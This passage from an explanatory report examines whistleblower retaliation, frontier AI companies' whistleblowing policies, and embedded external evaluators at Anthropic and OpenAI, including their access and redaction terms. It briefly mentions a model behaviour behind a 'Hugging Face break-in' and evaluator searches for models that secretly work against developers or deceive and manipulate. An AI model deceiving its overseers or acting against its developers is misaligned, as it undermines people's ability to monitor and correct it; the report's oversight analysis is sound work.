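A law against retaliation doesn't stop it from happening. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what happened to whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews, newspapers and academic papers.

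Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 clearly suffered retaliation and the evidence on three others was unclear, so the rate was between 57% and 67%. Organisations harassed between 27% and 37% of the whistleblowers and unjustly dismissed between 20% and 30%. At least four people received death threats. About half suffered damage to their careers, though at least five people's careers benefited.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. This fits a pattern of organisations ignoring or punishing internal reports and then facing public ones. At least 26 seemed to have moral motives, and at least ten also had a grudge. A company therefore can't show that a critic is insincere just by finding that she has a grudge.

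Beri and Baker make ten proposals for a government office that would take reports from AI insiders. They want the office to pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, and they want fines to be large enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law. They recommend a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who receive violent threats, anonymous reporting and strong computer security. They also want the office to be well staffed and funded, publicise itself, show that it gets results, and advise people who are unsure whether to report. This advice may be especially useful in AI, where a researcher may not know whether a strange result is a violation.

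The staffing proposal comes from experience at the SEC, which received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year. Critics say only 30 to 50 people sort them, which would mean about 500 to 830 tips each.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine works less well for the problem at the start of this section. If a dangerous practice is legal, there is no fine to share. Even when a company breaks SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A 30% reward, the top rate at the SEC, would be $300,000, far less than the $2 million in unvested shares that a whistleblower might lose.

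The retaliation figure also needs caution. With only thirty cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if the cases were a fair sample of all whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they were not. They chose the cases from lists of famous people whose reports had succeeded. An engineer whose manager thanks her and fixes the fault is unlikely to become famous, so the lists probably exaggerate how common retaliation is. They also leave out people who lost their jobs and never persuaded anyone. None of the cases involved a frontier AI company. The study is better evidence of what retaliation looks like than of how often an AI researcher should expect it.

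### What company policies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one. The new policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", such as a gap in testing or a failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework.

An OpenAI employee can take either kind of problem to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and gives an update within 30 days. Investigators then collect documents and interview people. For certain complaints, including retaliation, the company may follow up 30 to 45 days after closing the case to see whether the employee has had further trouble.

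OpenAI handles safety concerns through a different process, which it does not consider "a formal investigation". Compliance staff consult experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can send the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. If our biological-risk researcher reports her 14 results, the company might correctly tell her that the responsible executives have seen them and will launch anyway.

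That may frustrate her, but it is hard to see how a compliance officer could overrule specialists on whether a model is safe. The process is most useful when somebody has kept a result from the executives. It helps a researcher much less when the executives know about the danger and accept it.

The policy allows staff to go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. This addresses the main complaint that whistleblowers made to the SEC in 2024. But it also lists as misconduct any unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", along with mishandling restricted data and improper access to systems. These categories are broad enough to cover what OpenAI accused its three researchers of in October. Outside evaluators are third parties but not government authorities, so an employee who talks to an evaluator needs to know exactly what the company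 has authorised.

AIWI called OpenAI's updated policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company. It found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the earlier version. It also found that the policy did not mention several duties under SB 53, including monthly updates, quarterly summaries for directors, and the annual notice. OpenAI may do these things anyway. A more serious problem AIWI noted is that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court beyond what the law already requires.

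In January, AIWI described Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy as covering failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. That scope is narrower than OpenAI's, but Anthropic scored far higher on "speak-up culture" because of the commitments in its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy by then. Their internal rules could be excellent, but a researcher considering a job there would have to ask to see them.

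### Evaluators inside the companies

Legal protections and internal channels depend on an employee deciding to speak. An outside evaluator who works inside the company might find the problem without an employee reporting it. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught it.

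On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

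OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. The terms of the agreements vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
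|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking at training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

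*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the evaluators at Anthropic have no veto. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the size and schedule of Apollo's team, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. Transluce's publication terms are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

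METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can test versions of the model from different stages of the run and read OpenAI's monitoring records. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

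Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That reply is fair for a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

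### How redactions have worked

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The terms were better than those of the previous review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to METR's conclusions.

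Anthropic redacted important evidence from METR's accompanying report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to ask why. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company would not give the committee the full report either. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

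Anthropic's reason is serious, since a description of how to accelerate AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the public now has to trust METR instead of checking its evidence, so METR's independence matters a great deal. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies do supply access and free use of their models. METR still depends on those companies to give it access again. Readers also depend on METR to tell them how much a redaction matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assured readers that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report said so.

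Transluce has a partial solution. Its complete findings, including results on internal-only models, won't be public, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, whose members are responsible for overseeing the company's executives.

### How much evaluators help employees

METR's November review shows how an evaluator can help. An Anthropic researcher who announced that the company might already have crossed one of its own thresholds would have risked her job and her reputation with colleagues. METR published that judgement under its own name, so no employee had to be the first to say it. A month later, White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the accompanying report.

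Outside evaluation works best when the evidence is in records. The night before Challenger's launch, an evaluator with access to Thiokol's files could have found evidence of the damaged seals. But the managers overruled the engineers in a private discussion, and an evaluator would have learned about that only from somebody in the room.

OpenAI's terms are strictest about conversations with employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to speak privately because she fears the company would therefore have to let it know. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

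Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable, since an employee can misremember a meeting or repeat a rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which should discourage careless refusals. But asking for confirmation can expose the source. If three people attended a meeting at which an executive dismissed a failed test, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm what happened, the executive can be fairly sure that one of the three talked, and may guess which.

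An evaluator's presence could even add to an employee's risk, because she could get into trouble for speaking too frankly to the evaluator. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is right, he lost his job because he talked to METR.

OpenAI could reduce this risk without giving assessors access to any more files. It could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for truthfully answering an embedded assessor's questions, and tell staff what they must leave out of their answers. In its January policy, written before the assessors arrived, OpenAI promises protection for people who go to government authorities but doesn't mention evaluators.
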